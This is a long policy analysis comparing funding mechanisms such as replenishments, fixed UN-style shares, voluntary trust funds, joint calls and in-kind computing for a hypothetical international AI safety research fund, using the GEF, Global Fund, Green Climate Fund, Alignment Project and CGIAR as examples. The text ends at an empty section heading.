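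The threat did not work. In June 2009, the United States was $167 million behind on two earlier rounds, according to *The Mobilization and Management of GEF Resources* (Markie 2009). Citing the burden-sharing formula, Japan was withholding about $160 million, France $60 million, Germany $19 million and Austria $6 million. Together, these four donors were withholding about one and a half times as much as the United States owed. With other unfulfilled pledges, including an Italian contribution that never arrived, the shortfall came to about 18 percent of the resources planned for the round then under way.

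France, Germany and Japan released their money in 2013, although the large donors had still not fully met the conditions. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office reports that the three had become convinced that withholding put no pressure on the countries in default and only left the GEF with less money. The African Development Fund and the International Development Association (IDA), the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, have also ended the practice. The draft resolution for the GEF's latest round does not provide for withholding.

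An AI safety fund should leave out the hold-back too. It hurts researchers, and a government that is willing to default probably does not mind much if Japan withholds its contribution. A threshold like the GEF's 60 percent gives cautious donors some of the same protection, and it applies before the fund has promised any money.

### How burden shares drift

The GEF based its original burden shares on what donors had committed to IDA in 1993. By the 2010 round, the American share had dropped from 23.3 to 16.4 percent of pledges, and the Japanese share from 19.7 to 14.4 percent. The shares of Britain, Germany, France and Canada had grown, while those of Norway and Spain had barely changed. Because shares add up to 100 percent, a country's share could grow without the country paying more.

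The GEF's procedure makes the drift hard to reverse. Donors start from their shares in the last round, so a country that cuts its contribution starts lower next time, and one that gave more to help starts higher. Some donors check their contribution against an outside measure such as income per head, but others just follow their domestic budgets, and the GEF accepts this.

In the latest round, the low total was a more serious problem than the donors' shares. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 31 May* (2026) gives initial pledges of $3.9 billion, compared with $5.3 billion in the previous round. *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026), from the environmental group NRDC, describes this as the lowest replenishment in 20 years and notes that fewer countries contributed. The real fall is between 16 and 27 percent, because the older figure includes carried-over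 money and investment income and the new one may not. When donors drop out, the remaining donors' shares rise even if they give no more, and they may well take that as a reason to give less next time.

### A fund with fixed shares

The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, avoids most of this bargaining. Industrialised countries finance it in three-year rounds, and the UN scale of assessments determines their shares, so the parties to the treaty have to agree only on the total. If the example fund did the same, every extra $100 million on the target would cost Japan $6.9 million, and each finance minister could see before the talks began how much a larger target would cost their country.

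The Multilateral Fund explains that the Meeting of the Parties sets the total, based on a report by the treaty's expert panel. In 2023 the parties agreed on just under $1 billion, the largest replenishment so far, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. For 2027 to 2029, the panel's estimates range from $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, the Ozone Secretariat told delegates in July 2026. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* describes the panel's work as the groundwork for negotiations in November.

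These totals show that governments can agree on growing sums under fixed shares, but not that everyone pays on time. A safety fund would struggle to copy the needs estimate. The ozone treaty specifies which chemicals countries have to give up, so experts can work out roughly what replacing them will cost. Even so, their highest estimate is about 40 percent above their lowest. Nobody has a comparable list for AI safety, so an estimate would mostly be a judgement about how much money good research teams could absorb.

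Fixed shares also depend on the largest payers accepting them. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have made decisions by consensus for nearly 40 years, and a new fund cannot create that habit just by adopting a rule.

### Pledges that fall short of the target

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria asked for $18 billion in its eighth replenishment. At a summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, donors pledged $11.34 billion, including $4.6 billion from the United States, which had been cutting foreign aid all year (Devex, *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge*). By the end of March 2026, further pledges had brought the total to $12.65 billion, about 70 percent of the target. One reason for the shortfall was a 58 percent cut by France, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge*.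 The European Commission pledged €700 million only after the summit.

By that time donors had signed agreements for $2.8 billion and paid $921 million, which was 8 percent of the pledges the Global Fund was counting on. Such a low share is normal in the first months of a round. The Global Fund's *Update on Resource Mobilization and the Eighth Replenishment* (2026) reports that the seventh replenishment had brought in 7 percent at the same stage and the sixth 5 percent.

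The seventh replenishment is a better test of payment because most of its money should have arrived by now. The Global Fund had received $11.9 billion, or 86 percent of adjusted pledges, compared with 92 and 95 percent at the same point in the previous two rounds. Donors had paid about 97 percent of the $12.24 billion covered by signed agreements, and pledges without signed agreements made up about four-fifths of the shortfall. The example fund would do well to seek signed agreements in the weeks after the pledging meeting, while ministers still have their pledges in mind.

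The Global Fund also collected pledges at several events over a longer period instead of at one summit. This helped with donors that decide at different times of year, as the example fund's twelve payers would. But the Global Fund warns that this method needs a clear end date, because otherwise donors put off deciding. The GEF goes further and will accept pledges throughout its four-year round, according to Inter Press Service. This helps countries whose parliaments are slow to approve funding, but it also gives reluctant governments another reason to wait.

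### Cancelled pledges and a broken agreement

On paper, donors to the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries, have paid almost everything they pledged in its first two rounds. The fund's *Status of Pledges and Contributions* (2026) lists $9.32 billion in pledges and $9.31 billion in payments for the first round, which dates from 2014. For the second, it lists $9.87 billion in pledges, of which donors have paid all but about $22 million.

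The first of these lists shows a US pledge of $2 billion, fully paid, but the United States had originally promised more. *Trump reneges on $4B in Green Climate Fund financing* (Mersie, 2025) reported that the Trump administration withdrew $4 billion in pledges in February 2025. Of that, $3 billion was for the current round, which runs from 2024 to 2027 (Climate Funds Update, 2026). The other $1 billion must date from the first round, and if it is added back, donors paid about 90 percent of their first-round pledges. Cancelled pledges are removed from the total rather than counted as arrears, so a fund's payment record can look almost perfect even after its largest donor leaves. The United States also gave up its board seat when it left the fund in January 2026, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Announces the United States’ Immediate Withdrawal* (2026).

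Britain's case is more worrying because it had signed an agreement. The Green Climate Fund's *Contribution Agreement with the United Kingdom (GCF-2)* (2024) records that Britain signed for the current round in December 2024. In May 2026 it told the fund that it would pay only £0.8 billion of the £1.6 billion it had promised. GCF Watch's *Daily Updates* (2026) reports that this reduced the round's total from $10.6 billion to $9.6 billion. A civil society observer on the board argued that Britain legally owed the rest and that no donor to the fund had done this before. The board had no policy on arrears and postponed discussing one until its next meeting.

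The American and British decisions together removed $4 billion of the roughly $13.6 billion that donors had originally pledged for the round. *UK no longer top UN Green Climate Fund donor* (Gabbatiss, 2026) reports that the British cut was part of a wider reduction in climate aid. A safety fund might avoid such cuts if its money came from science or security budgets, but those budgets also shrink in some years.

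Eight of the example fund's twelve payers pledged to this round. The table shows what the Green Climate Fund had received from them in cash or promissory notes by 31 July 2026, 31 months into the 48-month round. The British pledge shown is the reduced one.

| Country | Pledged ($ million) | Received ($ million) | Share received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2,161 | 1,081 | 50% |
| France | 1,740 | 757 | 44% |
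| Japan | 1,224 | 612 | 50% |
| United Kingdom | about 1,000 | 807 | 81% |
| Canada | 334 | 294 | 88% |
| South Korea | 300 | 70 | 23% |
| Netherlands | 151 | 119 | 79% |
| Australia | 34 | 10 | 30% |

The cash arrives very unevenly. A country with a low percentage is not necessarily late, because donors can agree on different payment schedules. Part of the French and Canadian money is loans, which a research fund could not accept because its grants would generate no income to repay them.

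### Is three years too long for AI research?

The GEF's donors began talks in May 2025 and owed their first instalment in November 2026. The programme they agreed on in between will guide spending until mid-2030. That pace is workable for forest and fishery projects but harder for AI safety research, because a new type of model can make a research question urgent or pointless within months.

Suppose the example fund's donors set aside $60 million for studying the inner workings of one type of model, and a year later the leading companies switch to another type. The fund would have to spend the money on a question that now matters less, or ask twelve governments for permission to use it differently.

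A mid-term review would let the fund move money between programmes halfway through the round. If the fund awards grants at a steady pace, about half of its grant money is still uncommitted at that point. The review is useful only if the board can act on it without asking each donor again, since otherwise it becomes a second replenishment with the same arguments. In a three-year round, the fund would also have to wait eighteen months for permission to move money, which is a long time.

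An unallocated reserve is faster. The fund holds back perhaps 15 percent of its money to spend when something unexpected comes up. Treasuries dislike idle money, and some donors will ask why the fund needs their full pledge if it plans to leave part of it in the bank. The fund also has to avoid using the reserve to cover late payments, because that money would then be unavailable when something unexpected happens.

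A shorter first round, of two years for example, would require a smaller commitment from governments new to the fund and give them an early chance to change the terms. But talks on the next round would have to start within months, before the first grants had produced any results. The fund also could not promise to pay for the third year of a doctoral project unless it set the money aside at the start.

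Governments can avoid much of the difficulty by pledging money for three years and letting a scientific board choose the research topics every year, with some money held in reserve for surprises. Many donors will resist giving up that much control, since the GEF's donors settle the programme before they name a sum. This still seems better than fixing the topics for three years. A shorter first round is worth its extra cost mainly when the founding governments refuse to commit for longer.

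### What the example fund could safely promise

Suppose the example fund seeks $600 million to cover its whole budget for three years, including the secretariat. Donors pledge 80 percent of that and pay 85 percent of their pledges on time. These are fairly generous assumptions. At the Global Fund's recent rates, with 70 percent of the target pledged in one round and 86 percent of pledges received in another, the example fund would have $361 million.

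| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| Sought for three years | 600 |
| Pledged (80 percent) | 480 |
| Paid on time (85 percent of pledges) | 408 |
| Secretariat for three years | −30 |
| Unallocated reserve, about 15 percent | −60 |
| Left for grants and computing | 318 |
| of which grants | 184 |
| of which computing | 134 |

The last two rows keep the original budget's ratio of $110 million for grants to $80 million for computing. The fund can safely commit about $184 million to multi-year grants, a little over half of the $330 million it had planned. The largest cause of the shortfall is the $120 million that nobody pledged, ahead of late payments and the reserve. If the fund ignored late payments and promised researchers and computing suppliers the full $450 million pledged, it would be $72 million short.

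One government could cause nearly all of that shortfall. If a donor that had pledged 22 percent of the money stopped paying after its first annual instalment, it would leave $70 million unpaid. Under a hold-back clause, other donors could then suspend their own payments. If Japan and Germany had pledged their UN percentages and suspended their last two instalments, the fund would lose another $40 million.

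The fund also has to decide when to sign the grants. If $136 million arrives each year, it can award about $61 million in new three-year grants annually and set aside their full cost when it signs them. Grantees could then finish their projects even if every donor left. In the first year, though, they would spend only about $20 million of the $61 million, and the rest would stay in the bank, which finance ministries will dislike.

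The alternative is to sign grants whose later years depend on future payments. The GEF's draft resolution allows the trustee to make such agreements. A government agency with several sources of income could accept one, but a doctoral student would be taking a real risk. Computing is more flexible, since the fund can rent much of it a year at a time.

In July 2026 the Green Climate Fund's board endorsed a method that would let the fund hold less money in reserve. The method estimates how much the fund needs to get through a bad period and makes the rest available for projects. This would free up nearly $6 billion, according to GCF Watch. Board members from developing countries objected that the fund was still too young to rely on modelling, and the board agreed to start with a trial period. An AI safety fund would have no payment history to put into such a model, so in its first round it should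 commit only money it has already received. If some of the late $72 million arrives, the fund can spend it on extra computing time or add it to the reserve.

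## Voluntary trust funds and joint grant calls

A few governments can start a research fund without a treaty or a pledging conference by putting money into an account or a grant call that one of them already runs. The British-led Alignment Project began this way in July 2025 and announced 60 grants within seven months. But no funder was obliged to contribute for a second year, and by August 2026 the organisers had shelved the next round.

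### Three arrangements that need no treaty

The most formal arrangement is a trust fund at a development bank or the UN. Each donor signs an agreement with the trustee, which holds the money and pays it out on a board's instructions. The World Bank does this for the GEF, so the account works much as it does in a replenishment. Donors to a voluntary trust fund, however, don't negotiate a target or how much of it each will contribute.

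Setting up such an account still takes time. The World Bank's directors approved the Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks, in June 2022, and it awarded its first grants in July 2023. The UN's trust fund office usually charges 1 percent of each contribution, and the UN agencies that carry out projects generally add about 7 percent for overheads. If the example fund sent its $110 million of grants through that system, the charges would total a little over $8 million, nearly as much as the cost of its whole secretariat.

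A national agency can start sooner, because it already has staff, lawyers and a way of paying researchers. Partners send their money to the agency, or promise to pay for some of the projects it selects. The agency's own government then has more say than anyone else, and the programme depends on that government's budget and willingness to continue.

In a joint call, countries can cooperate without sending each other money. They publish one set of research questions and rank the proposals together, and each country pays only its own researchers. European research agencies have run such calls for two decades and refer to the arrangement as a virtual common pot. Finance ministries like it because the money stays in their own country. It also removes the usual complaint about free riders, since no country subsidises another's laboratories. However, a government may relabel research that it would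 have funded anyway.

Problems arise when the best proposals do not match the national budgets. Suppose Britain and Japan each set aside $6 million for a call and the Netherlands sets aside $2 million. Each project has one team from each of two countries, and each team costs $1 million, so the $14 million should pay for seven projects. The four best proposals all include a Dutch team, three with a British partner and one with a Japanese partner. The next four are all British-Japanese.

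The Dutch money runs out after the second project. The third and fourth then fail for lack of a Dutch contribution, and the proposal ranked eighth gets funded instead. The call ends with six projects funded and $2 million of Japan's money unspent. In a real common pot, that $2 million would have paid for the Dutch teams in the third and fourth projects, and the seven best projects would all have gone ahead.

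A small central fund can fix most of this. The European Commission has topped up many European joint calls, often by as much as a third of the total, and partners can use that money where a national budget runs short. In the invented call, a top-up of $2 million would cover the gap. A deeper weakness is that a virtual pot can pay only for research in countries that have both researchers and money, and a top-up would not help much with that. A good Kenyan team would depend on whatever Kenya could set aside, even if every other member wanted its work.

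### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the closest the AI safety institutes have come to creating a pooled international fund. It pays for research on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the project and launched it on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million (about $20 million), according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers anywhere could apply for grants of up to £1 million. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors said they might back commercial ideas. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic also supplied computing.

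By February 2026 new partners had brought the total to £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute lists sixteen backers, including itself.

| Type | At launch | Joined later | Known amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | UK AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Canadian AI Safety Institute | Australian AI Safety Institute | Canada: up to C$1 million |
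| Companies | AWS, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft | OpenAI: £5.6 million; AWS: up to £5 million in credits |
| Venture investors | Safe AI Fund | Sympatico Ventures | none |
| Philanthropies and other non-profits | CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy | none of their own |

CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, appears in the last row, but the money it provided came from the Canadian government. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* gives the project's launch total as $29 million, which must be in Canadian dollars, so Canada's contribution was worth roughly £0.55 million. The money was for Canadian research only, according to Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, so Canada joined a common fund on the terms of a virtual common pot.

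The public figures allow only a rough split by type of donor. OpenAI and Canada together gave about £6.2 million in cash, or 23 percent of the £27 million. OpenAI alone gave 21 percent, so companies gave at least that much. If the £27 million includes the AWS credits, companies gave at least 39 percent. If it excludes them, companies gave at least a third of a total of up to £32 million. Governments could have given between 2 and 79 percent. Most of the unattributed money probably came from British public bodies, since the project began with £15 million and only one foreign government, but the published amounts do not confirm this. Philanthropy's share is unknown.

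OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, nearly half of the £12 million that arrived after the launch, making it a much larger known donor than either foreign government. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money does not influence the selection process, though the application guidance allowed each funder to score proposals by its own criteria.

The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one application in thirteen. The average grant would be about £450,000 if all £27 million went into grants. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the winners work in eight countries and include economists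 at Yale and MIT and physicists at Stanford. The US government is not a backer, so the project supports American universities without any American public money. This is good for the research, but it is also an example of the free-rider problem.

The call ran quickly by the standards of international funding. Applicants had six weeks to send a short proposal, and shortlisted teams then had four weeks to develop it with an expert assigned by the institute. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* promised decisions by 19 November 2025. Ministers announced the grants on 20 February 2026, though some applicants presumably heard earlier. The whole process, up to the announcement, took less time than the GEF's donors spend negotiating.

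The shortlist also let the project spend OpenAI's money without a new call. When the money arrived, expert reviewers had already assessed many more good proposals than the project could afford, so the money paid for additional projects in the same round. A voluntary fund cannot know when donors will give next, but if it keeps a ranked list of unfunded proposals, it can spend a late contribution within weeks.

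The payment schedule works less well for small organisations. The guidance provides for monthly payments in arrears, after grantees report progress, and for advance payment only in exceptional cases. This suits a host agency, which never has to hand over much money at once. A large university can easily wait a month, but a new non-profit with three employees may have to borrow to pay their salaries.

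In February, both the institute and the government expected to open a second round that summer. By August, applications were closed and the institute thought a similar programme "unlikely" in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants, according to the project's website (UK AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*). The institute gave no reason. The first round had awarded more than £27 million, all that the partners had announced, so a second would have needed new money. None of the backers had promised any for a second year, but a doctoral student who had planned to apply that summer would still have lost the chance.

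The coalition needed sixteen backers to raise £27 million, or about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used. That one-time sum is less than a fifth of what the example fund would spend each year.

### The Network's $11 million

The Network has announced joint research money only once, and it did not pool the money. At its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to research on the risks of synthetic content (text, images, sound and video made with AI). NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* lists six separate commitments and describes no common account.

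| Donor | Commitment | Counted in the total |
|---|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million for one fiscal year | $3.8 million |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million | $3 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years | $1.8 million |
| Australia | $1.42 million a year | $1.42 million |
| AI Safety Fund | $1 million | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 | $0.25 million |

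These add up to $11.27 million, which matches the headline figure only if Korean and Australian funding is counted for a single year. Including all four years of Korean funding would bring the total to $16.7 million. Of the $11.27 million, governments provided 62 percent, foundations 29 percent, and a fund with both corporate and philanthropic donors the rest.

The largest commitment, USAID's $3.8 million, was to strengthen research and the safe use of AI in the countries where the agency worked. Research on synthetic content was one part of that, but much of the money was for work outside the Network's research agenda. The new administration then dismantled the agency. The administration cancelled 83 percent of USAID's programmes, according to The National's *American organisations hit by USAID cuts struggle to operate* (2025), and Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at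 Risk in USAID Tear-Down* described AI projects that had been cut or whose fate was unclear. It is uncertain whether any of the $3.8 million reached researchers. If none did, the joint commitment lost a third of its first-year value within months of the meeting.

The other commitments are hard to track because Korea and Australia planned to spend their money through their own national research programmes, and the foundations made their own grants. A trustee would have had to publish what each donor paid and which projects received it, as the World Bank does for the GEF. Without one, researchers in Seoul and Canberra could each do useful work under the shared agenda, but nobody would be responsible for compiling the results. The announcement encouraged several donors to spend money on the same subject, which has some value, but it did not create a fund.

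The AI Safety Fund's $1 million is the easiest part to connect to later grants. The fund's next calls included synthetic content as a subject. In December 2025 it announced 11 new grantees, who had received more than $5 million in total, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That total also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and tests of AI agents, so it does not show how much went to synthetic content.

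### A company-backed fund that nobody refilled

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with just over $10 million. Its donors were four AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), three foundations and the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The same four companies founded the Forum, an industry body. At first, a separate non-profit, the Meridian Institute, administered the money.

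This fund also started quickly, opening its first round of grants in April 2024, six months after its creation. The second round took much longer. Its last call for proposals closed in January 2025, and the fund announced the winners eleven months later. In June 2025, Meridian, the fund's administrator, announced that it was closing down, and the Forum took over the fund. A fund with few staff can lose most of a year when its administrator fails, even if its donors have paid in full. This fund also lost some independence, because an association of AI companies now manages money for research on the safety of those companies' products.

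The Frontier Model Forum's description of its fund used to invite researchers to register their interest in future rounds. The current version offers only narrowly defined projects paid for with the remaining money. The companies have grown enormously since 2023 and could afford to refill the fund, but there is no replenishment date by which they have to decide, and no minister or chief executive has to explain a refusal. The simplest remedy would be to set a replenishment date in the founding agreement.

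### CGIAR's fifty years of voluntary money

Two or three years are not enough to judge a way of funding research. CGIAR, a partnership of agricultural research centres, has relied on voluntary contributions since 1971. Its centres bred high-yielding rice and wheat that farmers now grow across much of Asia, Africa and Latin America. It is a good comparison for a safety fund because its results, as a safety fund's would be, are available to countries that don't contribute.

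CGIAR began without a treaty. The World Bank, two UN agencies, a group of governments and some foundations agreed to meet every year and announce what they would give. Each donor could choose which centres to support. In the early years, the World Bank often waited until the others had pledged and then filled gaps in the centres' budgets, which removed much of the uncertainty about their funding. A safety fund would benefit greatly from a donor like this, though it is hard to identify a government that would take on the role.

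Most donors at first gave centres unrestricted money, but over time donors wanted to choose the projects. Earmarked money rose from roughly a third of the total in the early 1990s to more than half by the early 2000s. Each donor had a reasonable case for earmarking, since a minister can explain a project on drought-resistant maize to voters more easily than a contribution to a centre's general budget. But the centres' directors increasingly had to follow the donors' projects and had less to spend on long-term work, such as keeping seed collections, that few donors wanted to claim as their own.

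In 2010 the members tried to reverse this. They created a central fund with the World Bank as trustee and gave donors three ways to pay into it, called windows. The governing council decided how to allocate money in the first window. Donors using the second could pick a research programme but not a project within it, and those using the third could pick a centre. Donors could still make separate agreements outside the fund with the centres, and many did.

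The new system brought in more money at first. CGIAR's income passed $1 billion in 2014, with about a third of it in the two pooled windows. Aid budgets then tightened, and within a few years the pooled share had fallen to around a fifth. Donors cut the flexible money first because no particular project would collapse if they did. These shares are not strictly comparable with those from before 2010, when unrestricted money went to individual centres rather than a common pool, but the direction is clear enough.

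CGIAR's survival counts in favour of voluntary funding, since donors have kept a large international research system going for more than fifty years without any legal duty to do so. The World Health Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change have also lasted for decades while relying heavily on voluntary money. But the common programme shrinks over time. If the example fund reached CGIAR's later proportions, its scientific board would control about $22 million of the $110 million for grants, and donors would choose the subjects of the other $88 million.

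Earmarks can attract money that a fund would not otherwise receive. Canada might have given nothing to the Alignment Project if it could not have spent the money on Canadian researchers. A safety fund could accept earmarked contributions but put a share of each, such as 20 percent, into the common pool. If a donor gave $10 million for research on cyberattacks, $8 million would go to that research and the board would decide how to spend the other $2 million. Some donors would go elsewhere, but the share taken from the rest would slow the drift that CGIAR experienced.

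### Paying in computing time

Many potential donors would rather give computing capacity than cash. In October 2026 the chip company NVIDIA pledged $250 million over five years for AI safety research in Britain. It will provide $50 million a year in computing for work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, according to Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026). Most of the computing is for the wider research community, and part is for Imperial College London and two new laboratories led by Oxford and University College London.

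One year of NVIDIA's computing pledge is nominally worth more than the entire Alignment Project and would cover 62 percent of the example fund's computing budget. But the fund could not use it for researchers in Nairobi or Seoul, and it does not cover salaries. British cloud companies are supposed to provide the capacity, but EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reported that in mid-October NVIDIA had not yet settled which companies or on what terms.

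The dollar figure also needs caution. A cloud company's credits presumably cost it less than their list price, and they are worth that price to a researcher only if he or she would have bought the same service from the same company. This matters little when the computing is a gift, but a great deal when a government offers computing time as its share of a joint budget and the other members pay cash.

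In a hypothetical case, a member of the example fund offers 10 million hours a year on the AI chips of its national supercomputer, and the other members agree to credit them at $3 an hour, or $30 million a year. Two years later, commercial suppliers rent out similar chips for $2 an hour, so the fund could buy the same hours for $20 million. Because of security checks and long queues, its researchers use only 70 percent of the hours, which are worth $14 million. If the agreement fixed the old price, the member still gets credit for $30 million, more than twice the value of the hours used.

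The best-known example of payment in kind is the ITER fusion project, whose members supply most of the reactor as finished components. When they founded the project in 2006, they gave each package of components a fixed value in a special unit of account, based on 1989 prices. A member that delivers a package receives that value as credit, whatever the package cost to make.

The rule sensibly prevents a member with an inefficient factory from passing its extra costs on to the other members. It also hides the total cost, because members do not have to disclose what they spend at home. In 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated that the reactor would cost $65 billion, about three times the ITER Organization's figure, and the two had no common set of accounts they could use to resolve the difference.

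Fixed credits also made it harder to change the design. If improving one component makes another country's component more expensive, that country has to spend more for the same credit, so it has good reason to object. The central organisation had too little cash to buy the part itself. Members also wanted their own industries to learn from the work, and they divided some components between countries. Europe and South Korea each make sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel, which have to fit together precisely. In 2022 engineers found that the edges of some sections were too far out of shape to weld as planned, and the repairs contributed to a delay of several years.

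Computing hours are much simpler than a reactor vessel, and a safety fund can avoid most of these problems with a few rules. It should credit only the hours that researchers use, at the price it could buy equivalent hours for that year. In the invented case, the member would get credit for $14 million instead of $30 million, and would owe the remaining $16 million in cash or additional hours. Someone independent should set the price, since every member with a supercomputer would argue for a high one.

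The fund would also need to limit the total contributed as computing time. The example fund plans to spend $80 million on computing and $120 million on grants and the secretariat, so it can use at most 40 percent of its income in that form. If members offered $130 million in computing time and $70 million in cash, contributions would equal the $200 million budget, but the fund would be $50 million short of the cash it needs for grants and the secretariat.

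### Speed against fragility

On the evidence so far, a voluntary scheme can make its first grants in about six to thirteen months, while the example fund's dues could not arrive before 2030 even on an optimistic timetable. Several generations of AI models will appear in that time, so the delay matters more for AI safety than it did for agriculture or fusion and is a strong reason to begin with voluntary money.

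The drawback of voluntary funding is that the fund has to persuade every donor repeatedly. Suppose five governments each have a 90 percent chance of renewing their contribution every year. After three renewals, the fund can expect to have kept about 73 percent of its original income, but the chance that all five are still contributing is only 21 percent (0.9^15). The fund should therefore assume that at least one of them will leave. The 21 percent figure treats the risks as independent, but in practice an economic crisis or a general turn against international spending affects several donors in the same year.

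This problem grows with the size of the fund. The Alignment Project could manage with one main host and a collection of smaller gifts. The example fund would need $200 million every year, more than five times the project's total. Governments do give voluntary sums of that size, but their finance ministries would soon ask what the others were paying, and the donors would still end up discussing what share each should contribute.

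Starting with voluntary contributions could still be worthwhile at a quarter of the planned size. Five or six governments might put $50 million into a single grant call hosted by a national agency. The founders could set aside the full cost of each grant at the outset more easily than in a replenishment, because they would not have promised a three-year programme and could match the size of the call to the money in the account.

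Britain is the obvious host, because its institute has run such a call and coordinates the Network. But it also shelved its own second round, so the partners would want a firm commitment. They could agree at the start to meet in the tenth month and decide whether to pay for a second call. By then the applications will show how much good research there is to fund, although most of the results will not be in. If the partners go ahead, they can move the money to a trustee, which would cost more and take longer but would end the fund's dependence on one government's budget. If the host cannot secure at least two other governments for the second call, it would be better to spend the remaining money on the ranked list and close the fund than to advertise a round that may never open.

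## Setting shares by national income

When donors compare contributions, most finance ministries will suggest that richer countries pay more. The UN calls this principle capacity to pay and has long used it to divide its costs. It is easy to turn into a formula, but under that formula the United States and China would pay two-thirds of the example fund's costs.

### The simplest formula

A member's share is its GDP divided by the combined GDP of all the members:

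share = member's GDP ÷ total GDP of all members

Each payer's bill is its share multiplied by the budget. The example fund's twelve payers have a combined GDP of about $80.9 trillion in 2026, so a $200 million fund would cost each of them $2.47 per million dollars of GDP. Germany, with a GDP of $5.47 trillion, would owe $13.5 million.

In Global Issues' *The Biggest Single Contributor to the UN Budget is also the Biggest* (2025), Mandeep Tiwana of the civil society alliance CIVICUS calls the UN's current formulas confusing and proposes charging every country a small percentage of its gross national income (GNI). GNI is GDP plus what residents earn abroad, minus what foreigners earn in the country. CERN already charges its members by national income.

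### How the UN turns income into a percentage

The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) lists the elements used to calculate the current scale, which covers 2025 to 2027. The calculation starts with each country's GNI, converted into dollars at market exchange rates. According to the United Nations, it can use a price-adjusted rate if the market rate would badly distort a country's income, as it did for Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela.

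The UN runs the calculation twice, with income averaged over three years and then over six, and takes the midpoint of the results. For the current scale, the three years are 2020 to 2022 and the six are 2017 to 2022. Each year from 2020 on therefore counts three times as much as each earlier year, but a bill for 2026 still depends on incomes that are on average almost six years old.

The next step is the debt adjustment, which lets countries below the World Bank's high-income line deduct an eighth of their foreign debt from their income, on the assumption that they repay the debt over about eight years.

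The discount for low income per head makes a much bigger difference. It applies to countries below the world average. If *T* is the world average and *y* is the country's own income per head, the UN reduces the income it counts by

80 percent × (*T* − *y*) ÷ *T*

A country with half the world's average income per head has its share cut by 40 percent. Kenya's GDP per head is roughly $2,600 and the world's is about $15,400, so its share would be cut by about two-thirds. This is fairly close to the actual scale, under which Kenya produces about 0.12 percent of the world's output and pays 0.037 percent of the UN's regular budget. Countries above the average make up the difference.

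Finally, the UN applies three limits. Every country pays at least 0.001 percent of the budget, or about $34,500 in 2026, and more than two dozen pay exactly that. Countries on the UN's list of least developed countries pay no more than 0.01 percent each, and no country pays more than 22 percent. Because of the least-developed limit, a country can pay more than another with a much larger economy. Bangladesh, which the scale treats as least developed, pays 0.010 percent. Kenya, which is not on the list, pays nearly four times as much, though its GDP is less than a third of Bangladesh's.

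After the United States and China, the largest payers on the resulting scale are Japan at 6.930 percent, Germany at 5.692, the United Kingdom at 3.991 and France at 3.858. The example fund's twelve payers together pay 71 percent of the UN's regular budget.

The United States and China together produce just over 42 percent of the world's output, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), and by coincidence they also pay 42 percent of the UN's regular budget. The United States produces 25.5 percent of output but pays only 22 percent of the budget because the ceiling limits its share. China produces 16.8 percent and pays 20 percent because it helps to cover both the American shortfall and the discounts given to poorer countries.

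### The argument over the next scale

The General Assembly has to adopt a scale for 2028 to 2030 by the end of 2027, and it has asked its Committee on Contributions to review the method before then. According to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions*, the questions still open after the committee's June 2025 session included how to deal with large jumps between scales and whether to recalculate the shares every year.

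China's share, for example, jumped by 4.75 percentage points at the start of 2025 (The Japan Times, 2024), or about $164 million a year at the current budget. China used to receive a discount for low income per head, according to GZERO Media's *The UN’s “major donor syndrome”*, and losing it probably caused part of the jump. A country whose income per head rises above the world average loses a discount that has already shrunk almost to nothing, but it also starts paying for other countries' discounts.

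China may cross the threshold again. On the IMF's 2026 figures, its GDP per head is about $15,400, almost equal to the world average, so a modest movement in the yuan could decide whether China gets a discount. The committee has also noted two other ways to set the threshold, which are to use a world average with debts deducted or to raise a fixed threshold with inflation. The first would lower the threshold and the second might, so the choice of method matters a good deal to China.

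A broader complaint is that the UN depends too much on its two largest payers. Brett Schaefer, who sat on the committee from 2019 to 2021, told GZERO Media that the UN could spread its costs more widely, so that one missed payment would do less harm. He also thinks it reasonable for large payers to want more control, because countries that pay very little can vote for budgets that others have to fund. A lower ceiling would spread the costs directly, but every other country above the floor would then pay more.

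### What the twelve would owe

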